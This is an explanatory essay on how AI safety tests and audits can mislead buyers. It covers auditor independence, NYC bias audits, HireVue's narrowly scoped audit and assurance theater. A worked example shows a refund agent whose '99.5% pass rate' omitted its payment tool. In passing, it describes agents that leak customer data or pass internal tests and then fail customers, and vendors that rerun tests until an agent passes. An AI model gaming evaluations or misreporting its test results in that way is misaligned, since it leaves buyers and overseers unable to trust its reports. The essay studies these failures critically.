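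Suppose a developer claims that it tests every new model for hacking ability before any employee can use it. An auditor with limited access could examine one model and read the company's reports on the others. With more access, the auditor could interview the testers and compare the test dates with the dates when staff first used each model. But the company might have left a model off the list it gave the auditor. To find such a model, the auditor would need trustworthy records of all the company's large computing jobs, and would have to check that each job matches a declared model. The highest levels are so demanding because ruling out deception requires checking what the company left out as well as what it handed over.

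A buyer who reads that a model's developer "has passed an independent audit" should ask how much the auditor took on trust and when the audit was done. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

Many of the paper's authors work for organizations that assess AI companies or might gain from more auditing, and two work for AIUC. They have a stake in the proposal, but they have also seen how little access outsiders usually get.

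### New York's compulsory bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is a rare working example of a law that requires outside audits. Under rules the city has enforced since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must obtain an independent bias audit within the year before they use the tool, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

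The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply, and 250 in each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 50, of whom 40 are from group A and 10 from group B, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

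The law doesn't require auditors to examine age or disability, and it sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.40 meets the audit requirement by publishing that figure, although the employer may face a claim under other discrimination laws. "Audited under Local Law 144" therefore means that somebody calculated the ratios, which provides less assurance than any of the four kinds above.

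Few employers seem to have published even this much. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have been within the law, because the rules cover a tool only if it plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge this for themselves. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law.

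Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*, including people who did the audits. The interviewees described difficulty getting data from employers and the companies that made the tools, and they disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. *Auditing Work* identifies four roles that auditors had taken on. It concludes that the law failed to establish an effective auditing regime, partly because it left key terms unclear and the companies involved had to work out what they meant. The small number of published audits supports that conclusion.

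In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office reported on how the city had enforced the law. The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, and had received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about these hiring tools, three quarters went to the wrong place. The small number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying, especially as few rejected applicants would know that a tool had scored them.

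### HireVue's account of its audit

A sound audit can still give buyers the wrong impression. HireVue sells video interviews and automated assessments of job applicants. In January 2021 it announced the results of an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, the firm of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. HireVue quoted the finding that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues."

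Alex Engler, a policy researcher who read the audit report, wrote in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021) that the audit covered only one use, a ready-made assessment for people early in their careers. It didn't examine HireVue's analysis of applicants' faces or its predictions of employees' performance, which had attracted much of the criticism, though a reader could easily assume it covered everything HireVue sold. HireVue announced at the same time that it was dropping facial analysis from new assessments.

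Even if the auditor examined that one assessment carefully and reached a fair conclusion, it was misleading to generalize from it to "assessments." A buyer of a different HireVue product would have learned little about that product from the audit. This is also a reason for an auditor to insist on a say in how the client describes the results.

### When the audited company pays

HireVue commissioned its own audit, and companies seeking an AIUC-1 certificate or a SOC 2 report also choose their own auditors. An auditor known for harsh findings may lose clients to one who is faster and more lenient. Frontier developers have even more influence. Brundage and colleagues report that these developers can substantially affect the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

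Letting a vendor choose which audit to publish can distort results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose an agent has a serious fault, and any one auditor has a 30% chance of missing it. A vendor that hires one auditor has a 30% chance of a clean report. If it can hire three in turn and publish only the best result, the chance rises to 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, assuming the auditors' mistakes are independent. The buyer sees one favorable report in either case. To judge it, the buyer needs to know whether the vendor ended any other assessment early or kept the result private.

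In *Schellman CEO*, published in *Fortune* in November, Desai (2026) makes a related criticism of the White House accord of September 2026, under which major AI companies agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and have their own work reviewed.

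Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may provide it. The argument is still good, and experience with Local Law 144 supports it, since Groves and colleagues found much the same confusion there over who could call themselves an auditor.

Desai also says that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the same firm helped design the controls it is evaluating. AIUC-1 raises this concern. According to Sigman, who works for Desai's firm, AIUC helps the vendor fill gaps in its safeguards and then tests those safeguards. A separate auditor helps, but the auditor mainly reviews evidence, and AIUC still runs the attacks. AIUC also writes the standard, accredits the auditors, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate qualifies an agent for.

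Zeltser compares this to credit ratings. Companies pay the agencies that rate them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would suffer if certified agents caused losses.

How much AIUC would lose if a certified agent caused damage depends on who pays the claims. According to Mindgard, a licensed insurer pays them, while AIUC earns commission, some of which may depend on keeping losses low. Suppose AIUC earned $20,000 on a policy, including a $5,000 bonus for low losses, and the agent then caused $2 million of damage. The insurer would pay the claim and AIUC would lose the bonus. AIUC might also lose the insurer as a partner, which could be a stronger incentive than the bonus. But these incentives apply only when the agent is insured, and a vendor can hold the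 certificate without buying a policy.

Changing who pays for an audit is hard. If an audit costs $40,000 and 200 shops want the result, each could contribute $200, but every shop would rather wait for the others to pay. The vendor would also have to let in an auditor it hadn't chosen. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other payment models. In the meantime, they recommend disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts that make it harder to seek out a favorable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing firms and the companies they audit.

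### Whether the market will improve

The AI assurance market is young, which is a reasonable defence of these schemes. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It projects more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption. That would require growth of about 30% a year. Independent firms are still a small part of the market and face many obstacles, and the government wants to support them. Growth alone would be poor evidence of quality, since a market in quick and lenient audits could grow just as fast.

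Accreditation is one way to improve the quality of audits. An accreditor checks the auditors so that buyers don't have to. ISO 42001 already has accreditation, and Schellman says it was the first certification body that ANAB, a US accreditor, approved for that standard. AIUC-1's auditors, however, answer to AIUC itself. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program for auditors of frontier AI, and above it an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

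Insurance could supply evidence of predictive validity, which safety tests seldom have. AIUC's founder Kvist told Fortune (2025) that liability will grow because agents promise to do the work for their users. An insurer that expects to pay for an agent's mistakes has reason to find out which tests predict them. It could compare the test results of agents that led to claims with those of agents that didn't, and drop the tests that didn't distinguish the two groups. This would take years and many policies, though, and ElevenLabs, an AI voice company, was only the first to buy a policy that relied on AIUC-1. Insurers also learn only about harms that lead to claims, so their records would miss any leak that nobody noticed.

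SOC 2's history suggests that these improvements need upkeep. Cheap, hurried reports have damaged its credibility even though it has professional standards, licensed accountants and peer review. New York's experience suggests that compulsory audits aren't enough either if nobody sets a criterion or checks who complied. AIUC-1 is better than both in one respect, because AIUC repeats its test attacks on the agent every three months. Buyers could judge its strictness far better if they knew how many agents fail those tests and how many of those lose their certificates.

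## Judging whether test results change decisions

Suppose a competent outsider runs a sound test and finds that the online shop's agent leaks customers' addresses. Customers are no safer until somebody repairs, restricts or withdraws the agent. Testing that cannot change a decision is a form of assurance theater, even if its evidence is sound. A company can choose a valid test, run it on the right version and hire an honest auditor, and then release the agent whatever the result.

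### Where the idea comes from

*Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, argues that organizations adopt formal rules and structures partly because outsiders expect a proper organization to have them. Following the rules strictly could disrupt the work, so organizations keep the rules from affecting it much, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. A vendor might set up an AI safety board because customers keep asking whether it has one.

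In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, the accounting professor Michael Power described an explosion of auditing in the UK and North America since the early 1980s, as audits spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. One of his concerns was that auditors increasingly checked an organization's control systems instead of its work. An ISO 42001 auditor can likewise check these systems without ever running the agent.

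Feffer and colleagues applied the term "security theater" to red teaming. The security expert Bruce Schneier popularized the term in *Beyond Fear* (2003) and later allowed that security theater can be worthwhile when people fear a danger more than they should. This is a poor defense of an uninformative safety test, because a buyer who doesn't know how often an agent leaks information can't tell whether their fear is excessive.

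### Deception, misreading and empty routine

A vendor's claim that its agent was "tested for data protection" could mislead a buyer in three ways without anyone lying, and a remedy for one may be useless for another.

| | What happened at the vendor | What would help | What wouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate deception | Staff found leaks through attachments and deleted those runs from the report | Outside access to the full records, protection for staff who speak up, penalties | Training, since the staff already understand the result |
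| Sincere misreading | A manager thought that a pass on typed requests also covered attachments | Training, and reports that list what the test left out | Penalties, which would make people hide their doubts |
| Empty routine | Engineers run the test the night before each launch, and everyone knows the launch will go ahead | A rule that ties the result to the release, and a person with the power to enforce it | A better test, whose results staff would file in the same folder |

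A buyer can start by asking what the vendor would have done if the leak rate had been 5%. Someone who has misread the test can usually still answer. People who run the test only as a routine may have no answer, as when the governance specialist's colleagues fell silent about withdrawing their product. Someone who intends to deceive the buyer may have a good answer ready, so the buyer also needs records. All three problems can occur with the same test, if engineers run it out of habit, a manager misunderstands it and a salesperson leaves out the failures.

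### How one company talked about its numbers

*Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) reports on six months of fieldwork in 2017 at a large US e-commerce and media company. Passi worked there as a data scientist while taking notes, and the researchers conducted more than 50 interviews.

One project aimed to predict which customers of a subsidiary would cancel their subscriptions. The better of two models was right about roughly 30% of the customers it flagged, which disappointed the director of data science. The disappointment faded even though the score didn't improve. The team argued that people cancel for reasons that no dataset records, and that a few correct predictions were better than none. It also replaced its yes-or-no labels, which drew attention to errors, with a list of customers ranked by risk, a change the director said would "deemphasize the 30%".

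That may have been reasonable, even if it sounds like theater. The subsidiary's technology chief said it would be "gold" to know that the 2,700 customers its staff contacted each month included all 500 who were likely to leave. Only 18.5% of that list would be likely to leave, a smaller share than the disappointing 30%, but the list would be valuable because it missed nobody. The 30% figure doesn't show how many departing customers the model missed. The team had tuned its models to avoid flagging customers who would stay. It had found a more favorable way to present its score, but it hadn't produced the number of missed customers, which the technology chief needed.

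In the second project, a data scientist had to predict which car loan applicants had credit scores above 500, the level at which lenders usually approved them. Some of the data gave only ranges, and many people fell between 476 and 525. After several other attempts, the data scientist deleted everyone in that range and reached an accuracy of 76%. The deleted cases were closest to the cut-off, where the model was most likely to be wrong. If these cases had made up a fifth of the people the model marked as above 500, and the model had been right about half of them, its accuracy would have been 0.8 × 76% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 71%. Someone testing the shop's agent would do much the same by dropping every reply where the markers disagreed about whether it was a leak.

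This time the result affected a decision. The business staff disliked the figures, couldn't follow the explanation of the model and refused even a pilot test, so the data scientist went back to work on the model. In the objections that Passi and Jackson report, the staff don't mention the deleted cases.

Passi and Jackson noticed that staff often broke disappointing numbers down into their parts but accepted good ones without doing the same. Breaking down a bad score can be good analysis, but a team that examines only its failures will find reasons to excuse some of them and won't discover which passes were mistakes. Staff also sometimes accepted results because they trusted the person presenting them.

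These were commercial predictions at one company, not safety tests, and the pressures may differ when people could get hurt. Passi may also have missed some distrust, because business staff hesitated to criticize the data science team in front of one of its members.

### Good support that few people used

At another company, the failure was closer to an empty routine. Nahar, Yang and colleagues had planned to improve a technology organization's templates, checklists and audits for responsible AI (*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, 2025). In 2023 they sat in on 15 meetings and working sessions, about 22 hours in total, and interviewed five staff members.

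The organization's governance team had written templates with step-by-step instructions and had trained and coached the data scientists. Yet in the project meetings it attended, responsible AI came up only once, in passing. One data scientist skipped a template's sections on fairness and validation and filled in only what helped with her immediate task. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the company required it. Another data scientist, when the researchers asked about possible concerns, immediately said the project had none.

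One team filled in its templates after doing the work, solely to show clients that it had complied. A client who received the forms would probably assume that the team had thought about harm while it could still change the design.

Nahar and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was motivation, not the quality of the tools. Their evidence shows that good tools and active support weren't enough, but because no team worked with worse tools, it can't show that quality hardly matters. The staff's resistance may also have been a sensible response to their jobs, since project teams put client deadlines first. The researchers saw only meetings at one organization and weren't allowed to record them.

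They then tried to change people's attitudes with "sticky stories", short accounts of surprising harm that a language model writes about a practitioner's own system. In one, a maintenance system learns that few people use an elevator and keeps postponing its repairs, although a disabled employee depends on it. In an experiment with 29 practitioners, those who saw sticky stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who saw ordinary stories, and found five times as many new categories of harm. But the experiment didn't measure whether practitioners acted on what they found, and a team could identify many harms and still release the same product on schedule.

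### What a company rewards

Older research supports the idea that people respond to their employer's priorities. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed practitioners about the organizational structures that help or hinder responsible AI work. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021) cites their study, among others, to support the point that people may ignore or misuse tools that don't fit their workflows and incentives. According to Deng and colleagues, practitioners often meet resistance from leaders when responsible AI work would cost money or delay a launch. One company told its staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of actively looking for harmful bias.

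An example shows how a sensible manager can ignore a test. Suppose the manager of the shop's agent will lose a $10,000 bonus if the launch is delayed. If the launch goes ahead, there is a 2% chance of a serious leak, which would cost the manager $50,000 in lost pay and the company $5 million. The manager's expected loss from launching is $1,000, which is less than the bonus, so the manager is better off launching. The company's expected loss is $100,000, which might easily justify a delay. A bonus that didn't depend on the launch date would change the manager's calculation, but training wouldn't.

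Time pressure can also keep test results from affecting a launch, if they arrive after the launch date. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and the rising cost of computing power are putting pressure on the people who evaluate the most advanced models.

Incentives can also favor testing. Deng and colleagues report that some practitioners' performance targets now include documentation, and that some teams took responsible AI more seriously once customers asked for it. A buyer's questions may therefore influence what a vendor does. But people can meet a documentation target by writing documents that no one acts on.

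Checklists can help staff who already want to act. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. Fairness work at these companies often depended on a few committed individuals. The practitioners thought a checklist could strengthen these individuals' position if it fitted the team's way of working and the company's culture supported it. An engineer could then point to a required step instead of asking a colleague for a favor.

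Madaio and colleagues also describe how checklists fail. Airline pilots skipped items that seemed redundant, or ran several items together, and missed critical actions. Researchers recommended, among other things, that the co-pilot read out each item for the pilot to confirm, and that airlines adapt the lists to their own procedures. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, is a study of AI practitioners adapting fairness checklists. Adapting a list can make it more relevant, but it also lets a team remove awkward questions. Leaving a list unchanged has drawbacks too. Drawing on industry experience, Hollanek, Vignali and colleagues (2025) report in *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* that long checklists, written in technical language other departments can't follow, lead teams to bypass or underestimate important decisions.

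### When people do care

Commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation, because concerns also get lost in organizations whose purpose is to protect people. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who worked on AI systems to combat human trafficking, including police officers, researchers, developers and charity staff.

Some concerns led teams to change their systems. The makers of a chatbot for people at risk of exploitation assumed that an abuser might be watching the screen, so they required no accounts, collected no IP addresses and added a button for leaving quickly. Another team decided not to collect photographs of workers, which frontline staff wanted, because it judged the risk to the workers too great.

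People narrowed other concerns, postponed them or left them to others. An investigator reduced responsible AI to checks for bias and data quality, which left out whether it was right to collect the data at all. A researcher who prepared artificial data to protect victims' identities accepted that someone might one day reverse-engineer it, but put off dealing with that problem until it arose. One developer considered ethics the responsibility of whoever used the technology. Another wanted to work closely with the people who would be affected by a tool related to forced labor, but had no money, contacts or mandate to do so, and lost motivation.

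Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on participants' accounts of their work and didn't observe it, so some accounts may be too flattering or too harsh. But the examples are useful to a buyer because, in each one, knowing that the vendor was sincere wouldn't have been enough to tell what it did about a concern. The shop can ask what happened to a particular concern, such as leaks through attachments. The vendor may have changed the agent, tested something narrower, postponed the work, left it to the shop or lacked the money to do it.

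### Signs that a result has force

Five signs can help a buyer judge whether a vendor acts on its tests. A vendor can fake each of them.

A dated test plan can show that the shop's vendor set its 1% limit before the official test, but the vendor might have run the test privately first or chosen a limit so high that no version could exceed it. It might also change the limit when a result comes close. Forkast, a news site, reports that the expert panel for a 2026 safety index accused leading AI companies of "moving goalposts" by weakening or voiding commitments to pause near certain danger levels. A company can have good reasons to revise a limit, but it should publish the old limit, the new one and the reason before it sees the next result.

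A buyer can ask the vendor to name a person who can stop the release, but the vendor might name a junior employee or a manager whose bonus depends on the launch. The buyer should also ask who can overrule this person and whether doing so leaves a written record. A committee isn't necessarily better. Deng and colleagues found that algorithm review boards are still rare and that existing ones often lack clear authority or resources.

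**A record of delayed or changed releases** is stronger evidence than a policy because a delay usually costs money. But a vendor could say a delay was for safety when its payment system wasn't ready, or count trivial edits as safety changes. The buyer should ask which test result led to each delay or change, and check that the result came first.

A vendor can report ten harmless failures and leave out the one that exposed bank details. It can also delete difficult cases, as the data scientist did with the credit scores. If the test plan lists 60 scenarios, the report should account for all 60, including passes, failures and any scenarios the testers excluded, with the reasons for excluding them.

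After an agent fails a test, engineers may fix it only against the exact attacks in that test, leaving it open to slight variations. They may also rerun the test until the agent passes. Suppose an agent's true leak rate is 1.5% and it passes if it leaks no more than five times in 500 requests. If the results vary only by chance, it has about a 24% chance of passing once and about a 75% chance of passing at least once in five tries. The buyer should ask for the results of every run and for the retest to include some new attacks.

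A whole sequence of events is harder to fake than a single piece of evidence, so a buyer could choose one failed test from the past year and ask for records of the test plan, the result, the decision, the change to the agent and the retest. The dates and version numbers in those records should be consistent.

### Is it theater or a good product?

Deng and colleagues use the term "symbolic compliance" for procedures that satisfy a regulator without changing what a company does. They cite Edelman's research on US discrimination law, which showed that courts could treat a company's procedures as evidence of due diligence even when its practices hadn't changed. Waldman later found a similar pattern in privacy law.

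But a procedure that starts as symbolic can produce staff and records that matter later. Suppose the vendor hires an engineer mainly to fill in customers' safety forms. Two years later, that engineer may know the agent's past failures better than anyone else. If a big customer then demands proof that the vendor has fixed a leak, the engineer has the records, and managers have a reason to listen. Power (2019) argues in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* that auditing doesn't inherently undermine an organization's values and may enhance them.

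Deng and colleagues offer some support for this more hopeful view. They describe growing numbers of specialist roles and internal databases of failures, and companies that hire staff and write policies because they expect regulation. However, most of this evidence comes from comparing different people in different years. One study returned to the same 26 practitioners after three years. They perceived that people were taking AI ethics more seriously, but that doesn't show that any release changed. A buyer could check for progress by comparing the vendor's last several releases. If the safety process is having more influence on releases, a growing share of serious findings should lead to repairs, and the safety staff should be gaining authority as well as paperwork.

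If a test has never stopped a release, the product may simply be good. Suppose one release in ten has a serious fault, the test always catches it and the company always acts. The chance that 12 releases in a row go ahead is still 0.9¹², or 28%. For 50 releases, it is only 0.5%. A year of monthly releases without a delay is therefore weak evidence that the test is just for show, but 50 releases without one would need explaining. Engineers may, for example, find and fix faults earlier because they know the test is coming.

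| Evidence | If the product is good | If the test has no force |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found during development | Engineers fixed them before the final test | Serious faults stayed open through several releases |
| Reports from customers and outside attackers | Few serious faults, although people looked hard | Serious faults that the company missed or already knew about |
| A close or failed result | The limit stayed the same and someone acted | The company changed the limit or made an exception |
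| A fault planted on purpose | The test caught it and the manager held the release | The release went ahead |

The planted fault is the most useful of these because nobody has to wait for a real failure. The vendor could reopen an old leak in a trial copy of the agent that holds only invented customer records, and put it through the usual approval process. If the test misses the leak, the vendor needs a better test. If the test catches it and the manager still approves the release, the vendor needs to change who approves releases or what it rewards. Staff who expect the drill will probably be more careful than usual, so an outsider should choose the fault and the date without telling the manager.

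## Judging and rewriting the claim that an agent was tested for safety

Few buyers can persuade a vendor to plant a fault in its agent, and most have to start from a claim on a sales page. Suppose the online shop wants a second agent to decide on and pay refunds, and finds one that its vendor advertises as "safety tested, 99.5% pass rate". The shop can first look for what the vendor has published about the test, though for most agents it would find very little.

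### What vendors publish

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* what the developers of 30 widely used agents had made public by the end of 2025. Eight of the 45 items they looked for concerned safety, including guardrails, outside testing and known incidents. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards, which are documents that report a system's tests and risks.

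The University of Cambridge's summary of the Index, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gives slightly different figures for how much safety information was missing.

| Type of agent | Number in the Index | Missing, according to Staufer and colleagues | Missing, according to the University of Cambridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise agents, which automate business tasks | 13 | 66% | 63% |
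| Browser agents, which use websites for people | 5 | 60% | 64% |
| Chat agents | 12 | 44% | 43% |

The two sources disagree about whether enterprise or browser agents are less well documented. That order means little, because there are only five browser agents with eight items each, so a single item changes their figure by 2.5 percentage points. In both sources, chat agents are clearly better documented than the other two kinds.

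The refund agent would count as an enterprise agent. Businesses often build such agents on another company's platform, and Staufer and colleagues found that these platforms generally leave the choice of guardrails to the customer. An outside firm did penetration testing (an authorized attempt to break in) on one of them, HubSpot's Breeze, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. The refund agent's vendor has published a result without a method, which is hardly more useful.

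Missing information doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. The researchers used public documents and correspondence and did not test the agents themselves. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and only four made substantive comments. Some vendors may show test reports to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, so the shop should ask before it assumes that no test was run. But developers do publish test results when it suits them, since nine of the agents had published scores on capability benchmarks. A year earlier, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had also found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about their safety. The two editions chose agents by different rules, so comparing them can't show whether disclosure has improved.

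### How far companies trust their own tests

Companies that use agents also have doubts about testing. VentureBeat's *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* (2026) reports on a June survey of 157 people at companies with at least 100 employees. Sixty-six percent said their company already allowed some deployment without human review or was building systems to do so within a year. Only 5% fully trusted the automated evaluations that would decide such releases. Half said their company had released an agent or feature that passed internal tests and then failed in front of a customer, and a quarter said this had happened more than once.

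The gap between 66% and 5% may be less alarming than it looks. The 66% includes companies still building such systems, and would also include a company that let a single minor agent run without review. A company can sensibly let an agent sort internal documents even if it has doubts about the tests. "Fully trust" is also such a high standard that a careful person might never choose it for any test.

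The sample was self-selected, so companies that had suffered a failure may have been more likely to take part. It was also small, and the 5% amounts to about eight people. Chance could easily produce the gap VentureBeat warns about, in which 54% of larger companies had a failure against 48% of smaller ones, because the groups had roughly 57 and 100 respondents. In a July survey of 108 companies, summarized by Renascence, 13% trusted automated evaluation, and 49% reported a failure after a passed test, almost the same share as in June. The surveys are good evidence that agents sometimes pass a company's tests and then fail its customers, but they can't show how common this is across all companies.

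The most common reason people gave in June for distrusting automated evaluation, at 29%, was that its results didn't match real-world outcomes. The refund agent's pass rate has the same problem.

### What the 99.5% covers

The shop asks for the test records, which show that the vendor ran 400 scripted chats in which a tester posed as an unhappy customer. It ran them on the base model, which is the language model inside the agent, with a one-page sample refund policy and no refund tool. An employee marked a reply as a failure if it insulted the customer or promised a refund that the policy ruled out. Two replies failed, both by promising such refunds. The other 398, or 99.5%, passed, so the figure on the sales page is correct.

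With two failures in 400, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.06% to 1.8%. The shop handles 20,000 chats a month. If those chats resembled the ones in the test, it could expect the following number of failures:

| Failure rate | Failures per month |
|---|---|
| 0.06%, the lower end of the interval | 12 |
| 0.5%, the rate in the test | 100 |
| 1.8%, the upper end of the interval | 360 |

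With a result of 99.5%, the shop's manager still has to deal with 100 customers a month, and possibly 360, who have a written promise the shop never meant to make. Someone who sees only the percentage may think the product is nearly perfect.

Some real chats will be easier for the agent than the script, and others will be harder. Most customers only want to know where their parcel is, which gives the agent little opportunity to fail. Others will lie about what they ordered, argue for an hour, or come back the next day with a trick they found online. The test doesn't show whether the agent will fail more or less often in real chats than it did with the script.

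A more serious problem is that the test included no way to pay a refund. The agent the shop would install could pay the wrong amount, pay twice or pay the wrong person, and the vendor's test couldn't have detected any of this. The figure of 360 is therefore not an upper limit on wrong refunds. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 chats each month come from people asking for refunds the shop doesn't owe them, and the agent pays 20% of these. At an average of $80, the shop would lose $16,000 a month. The vendor could have got the same test result whether the agent pays 1% of such requests or 50%.

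### When an unsupported claim becomes deceptive

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, including those involving AI products. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, explains how it might apply to safety claims. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a customer acting reasonably and is material, meaning important to the customer's choice. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. Unfairness is harder to establish because the FTC has to show actual or likely substantial injury that customers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

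The refund agent's claim could be deceptive even though its number is correct. A reasonable buyer would assume that a vendor who calls a refund agent "safety tested" has tested it paying refunds. The missing tool is material because the shop probably would not buy the agent on this evidence if it knew the test left that tool out. Even if the salesperson sincerely believes the claim, that is a weak defense if the question is how a reasonable customer would understand it. The vendor might be in a stronger position if the sales page said clearly that the test covered only the base model. These arguments may not settle the matter, because a regulator or court would look at the whole page and at whatever else the vendor told the shop.

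A precise claim is easier to challenge than a vague one. Brinsa points out that a word such as "sandboxed" can be harmless embellishment in one setting and a testable claim about the product in another. A vendor might therefore reduce its legal risk by deleting "99.5% pass rate" and keeping "safety tested". Buyers would then know even less, so the absence of numbers doesn't show that a vendor is being modest.

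The FTC is examining safety claims by the largest AI developers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed subpoenas to both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. The investigation began in the summer of 2026. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the subpoenas went out on October 14 and run to more than 50 pages each. The FTC requested marketing materials as well as documents about safety incidents and safeguards, which would let it compare what each company told customers with what its staff knew at the time. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, report that the investigation also involves METR, the independent testing organization. An outside evaluator's files could show whether a developer had a reasonable basis for a claim.

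The FTC has not announced any finding against these companies. On the day it sent the subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Those allegations are also unproven.

A vendor may face more legal risk from what it claims about an agent than from the agent's abilities. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the FTC has cut back its enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false statements about them. For example, Growth Cave said its software would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of setting up and running an online course. According to DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, the FTC alleged that users had to upload their own advertisements, set appointments and write the messages to customers themselves.

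A settlement in Texas is closer to the shop's situation. Pieces Technologies sold software that summarizes patients' conditions for hospital staff, and at least four major Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. The Texas Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) that the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals.

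Showing that an error rate is very low takes a lot of evidence. To support a severe-error rate below 1 per 100,000 with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At two minutes per summary, that would take 10,000 hours.

WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) describes what Pieces agreed to do. For five years, whenever it advertises a metric for its products' outputs, it must either explain what the metric means and how it calculated the figure or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations, including risks to patients, and may not misrepresent its testing methods.

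The first of these terms would require the refund agent's vendor to define "pass" and describe the procedure, so the shop would learn that the refund tool was missing. The auditor option would help less, because an auditor could truthfully confirm that 398 of the 400 chats passed and the shop still wouldn't know what was in them.

Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces denied any wrongdoing and maintained that it had not misrepresented its hallucination rate. The settlement included no financial penalty and meant that no court decided whether the claims broke the law. But the case shows that a state may apply consumer protection law to claims that one business makes to another, as Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law to enforce against B2B clinical health* emphasizes.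 The shop would probably prefer not to rely on this, because a settlement comes long after the purchase.

### Answers that should stop a purchase

The terms of the Pieces settlement are a useful starting point for a buyer's own questions. The shop could ask the refund agent's vendor these:

| Question | Answer that should stop the purchase |
|---|---|
| What did you run the 400 chats on? | "The same model is inside the agent, so the result carries over" |
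| What counted as a failure, and what happened in the two failed chats? | Nobody can state the rule, or nobody kept the replies |
| With the refund tool connected, how often does the agent pay refunds that the shop doesn't owe? | The vendor hasn't measured this and won't let the shop measure it on a trial copy |
| How often does it refuse refunds that the shop does owe? | The vendor counts every refusal as safe |
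| Which version will we get, and what has changed since the test? | The vendor can't identify the version, or will change it without notice |
| Which serious faults are still open? | A known trick gets refunds without an identity check, and the vendor has no date for the repair |
| What limits the amount the agent can pay? | Only its written instructions |
| Will you put your description of the test in the contract? | The vendor will advertise the claim but won't sign it |

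Some of these answers mean only a delay. A vendor that admits it never tested the agent with the refund tool can connect a trial payment service and run the test next week. The first answer in the table is more worrying, because a vendor that believes it has already tested the agent has no reason to test it again.

The last question is useful because a company's lawyers usually read its contracts more carefully than its sales page. A vendor can reasonably refuse to guarantee that the agent will fail in fewer than 0.5% of future chats, since the vendor doesn't control the shop's customers. But it should be able to state in writing what it tested, when, and with what result.

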